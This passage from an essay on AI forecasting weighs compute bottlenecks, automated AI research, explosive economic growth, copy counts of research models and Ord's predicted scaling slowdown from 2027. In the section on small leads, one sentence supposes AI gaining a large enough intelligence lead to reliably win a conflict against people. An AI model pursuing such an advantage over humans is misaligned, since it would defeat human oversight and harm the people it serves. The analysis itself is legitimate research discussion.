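Leaving out experiments could well change the forecast. A million AI researchers can think of more ideas than a thousand can, but with the same computers they can't test many more. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that the feedback dies out if research labour and research compute can't easily replace each other.

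Past algorithmic progress also depended partly on growing compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports an estimate that algorithms improved training efficiency 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. If the efficiency of running models depended on growing compute to the same extent, Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 would fall below 0.6. There is no direct evidence that it does. The notes add that larger computers may make new kinds of algorithm possible, which would make an explosion more likely.

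A model can also include the rest of the economy, where better AI earns money that pays for more research and hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and it reached a singularity within six years. Their World Commerce Review column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, puts the threshold for fully explosive growth at automating just 13% of tasks. They say this figure assumes no bottlenecks from tasks only people can do. They consider such bottlenecks important, but found that fast enough automation can offset them.

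In a July note on a paper co-written by two of its researchers, METR (2026) lists shortages of data, compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. The two researchers don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their conclusion seems right, given such wide ranges. Ord adds that measuring returns over a short period can't settle the question, because they may rise or fall later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI already speeds up the company's own work, but calls full self-improvement "not inevitable".

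### Small leads and many copies

We also can't infer much from logarithmic returns about how large a lead AI needs. Chess programs passed every human player even though each tenfold increase in computing power added only about 240 rating points. By the LessWrong essay's estimate, a 100-point IQ gap would let the smarter side reliably win a conflict if it could choose what the conflict was about. At 50 points a year, AI would open that gap in two years, or in one year if progress were twice as fast, long before questions about an IQ of 1,000 mattered.

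AI can also outproduce people without being much smarter. Redwood Research guesses that when AI research is first fully automated, a company could run 20,000 copies of a model about as good as the tenth-best human researcher, each working 50 times as fast as a person. Together the copies would do the work of a million researchers. Faster thinking accounts for only a factor of five in their speed, and the rest comes from working all hours, coordinating better and switching to faster models for easy steps.

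Redwood Research's median guess is that effective compute would then grow by six orders of magnitude within a year. At the rates above, this would give about 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed, the equivalent of four billion workers. Each copy would be about six standard deviations better than the best person in a typical research field, a larger gap than the roughly five standard deviations between the best person and the median in a field of two million. Most of these inputs are guesses, and copies working in parallel would often duplicate one another's work. But the logarithm applies only to how able each copy is, and the increase in numbers and speed alone would multiply the labour by 4,000.

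### What is a step in ability worth?

In *Three Observations*, Altman claimed, without offering evidence, that the value to society of linear increases in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". He concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds one step of ability, and each step multiplies the value of AI by m. If m is 3, spending ten times as much brings only three times the value. If m is 10, value keeps pace with spending, and if m is 30, larger investments return more per dollar than smaller ones. When m stays constant, value is exponential in ability and follows a power law in resources. If value is super-exponential in ability, m keeps rising and eventually exceeds 10, wherever it starts.

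The best evidence for the claim comes from differences among people. Redwood Research notes that the best scientists at an AI company seem to get far more out of their compute than the median scientist, so returns to research talent look steep near the top of the human range. But they might flatten just beyond that range, and in some fields being much better than the best person may help little.

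Time horizons suggest a more modest estimate. If a task is worth what a person would charge for it, a model with ten times the horizon can do tasks worth ten times as much. Horizons and effective compute have both been growing about tenfold a year, so m would be about 10, which is just enough for value to grow as fast as resources. This estimate leaves out anything no person could do at any wage, such as finding a cure that human researchers would never have found, and those achievements might be worth the most.

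Altman also observed that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold each year. This benefits users but gives developers little time to recover the cost of each improvement. AI's value to society can therefore grow much faster than the revenue that pays for the next model.

In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord accepted that financial returns might grow very quickly with ability. He argued that if they grew more than proportionally to the resources spent, this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Their spending doesn't show that returns are that good, because investors also fund things that never pay off. Ord mentioned the possibility of AI replacing more than half of all human labour. The value of that would be enormous but finite unless the economy itself began to grow explosively, so wages alone can't keep value growing super-exponentially for long.

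### A slowdown from 2027?

Ord is more pessimistic about compute itself. He argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning scales poorly and that growth in pretraining compute had stalled. More of the remaining progress would have to come from letting models think for longer, which he concluded lengthens timelines. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he predicted "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027.

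He gave the date because developers could still scale up reinforcement learning somewhat cheaply. He estimated that they could increase its compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Each further increase would then multiply the cost of the whole training run. He also expected reinforcement learning to help mainly with skills that a program can check and that companies care about, so test scores would overstate progress on other skills.

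Thinking for longer adds to the cost of every task. According to the summary in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argues in one essay that the cost of running AI agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do. Tests that ignore cost would hide this. Ord therefore said that he wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising in 2026, partly because of higher spending on inference.

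They rose faster than before, and models solved famous problems sooner than most people had expected. His expectation of a small slowdown in 2026 looks wrong, though most of the evidence comes from tests that don't penalise cost. The sharp fall in loss that OpenAI reported for its newest models also counts against the idea that pretraining had stalled, unless the fall is a measurement artefact, as Ord suspects.

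Ord's main prediction is about 2027, so it could still come true. It depends on compute remaining the main source of progress. METR tentatively credited most of the recent acceleration inside Anthropic to AI's help with research, not to faster growth in compute. If that help keeps growing, progress could stay fast even if Ord is right about every scaling curve.
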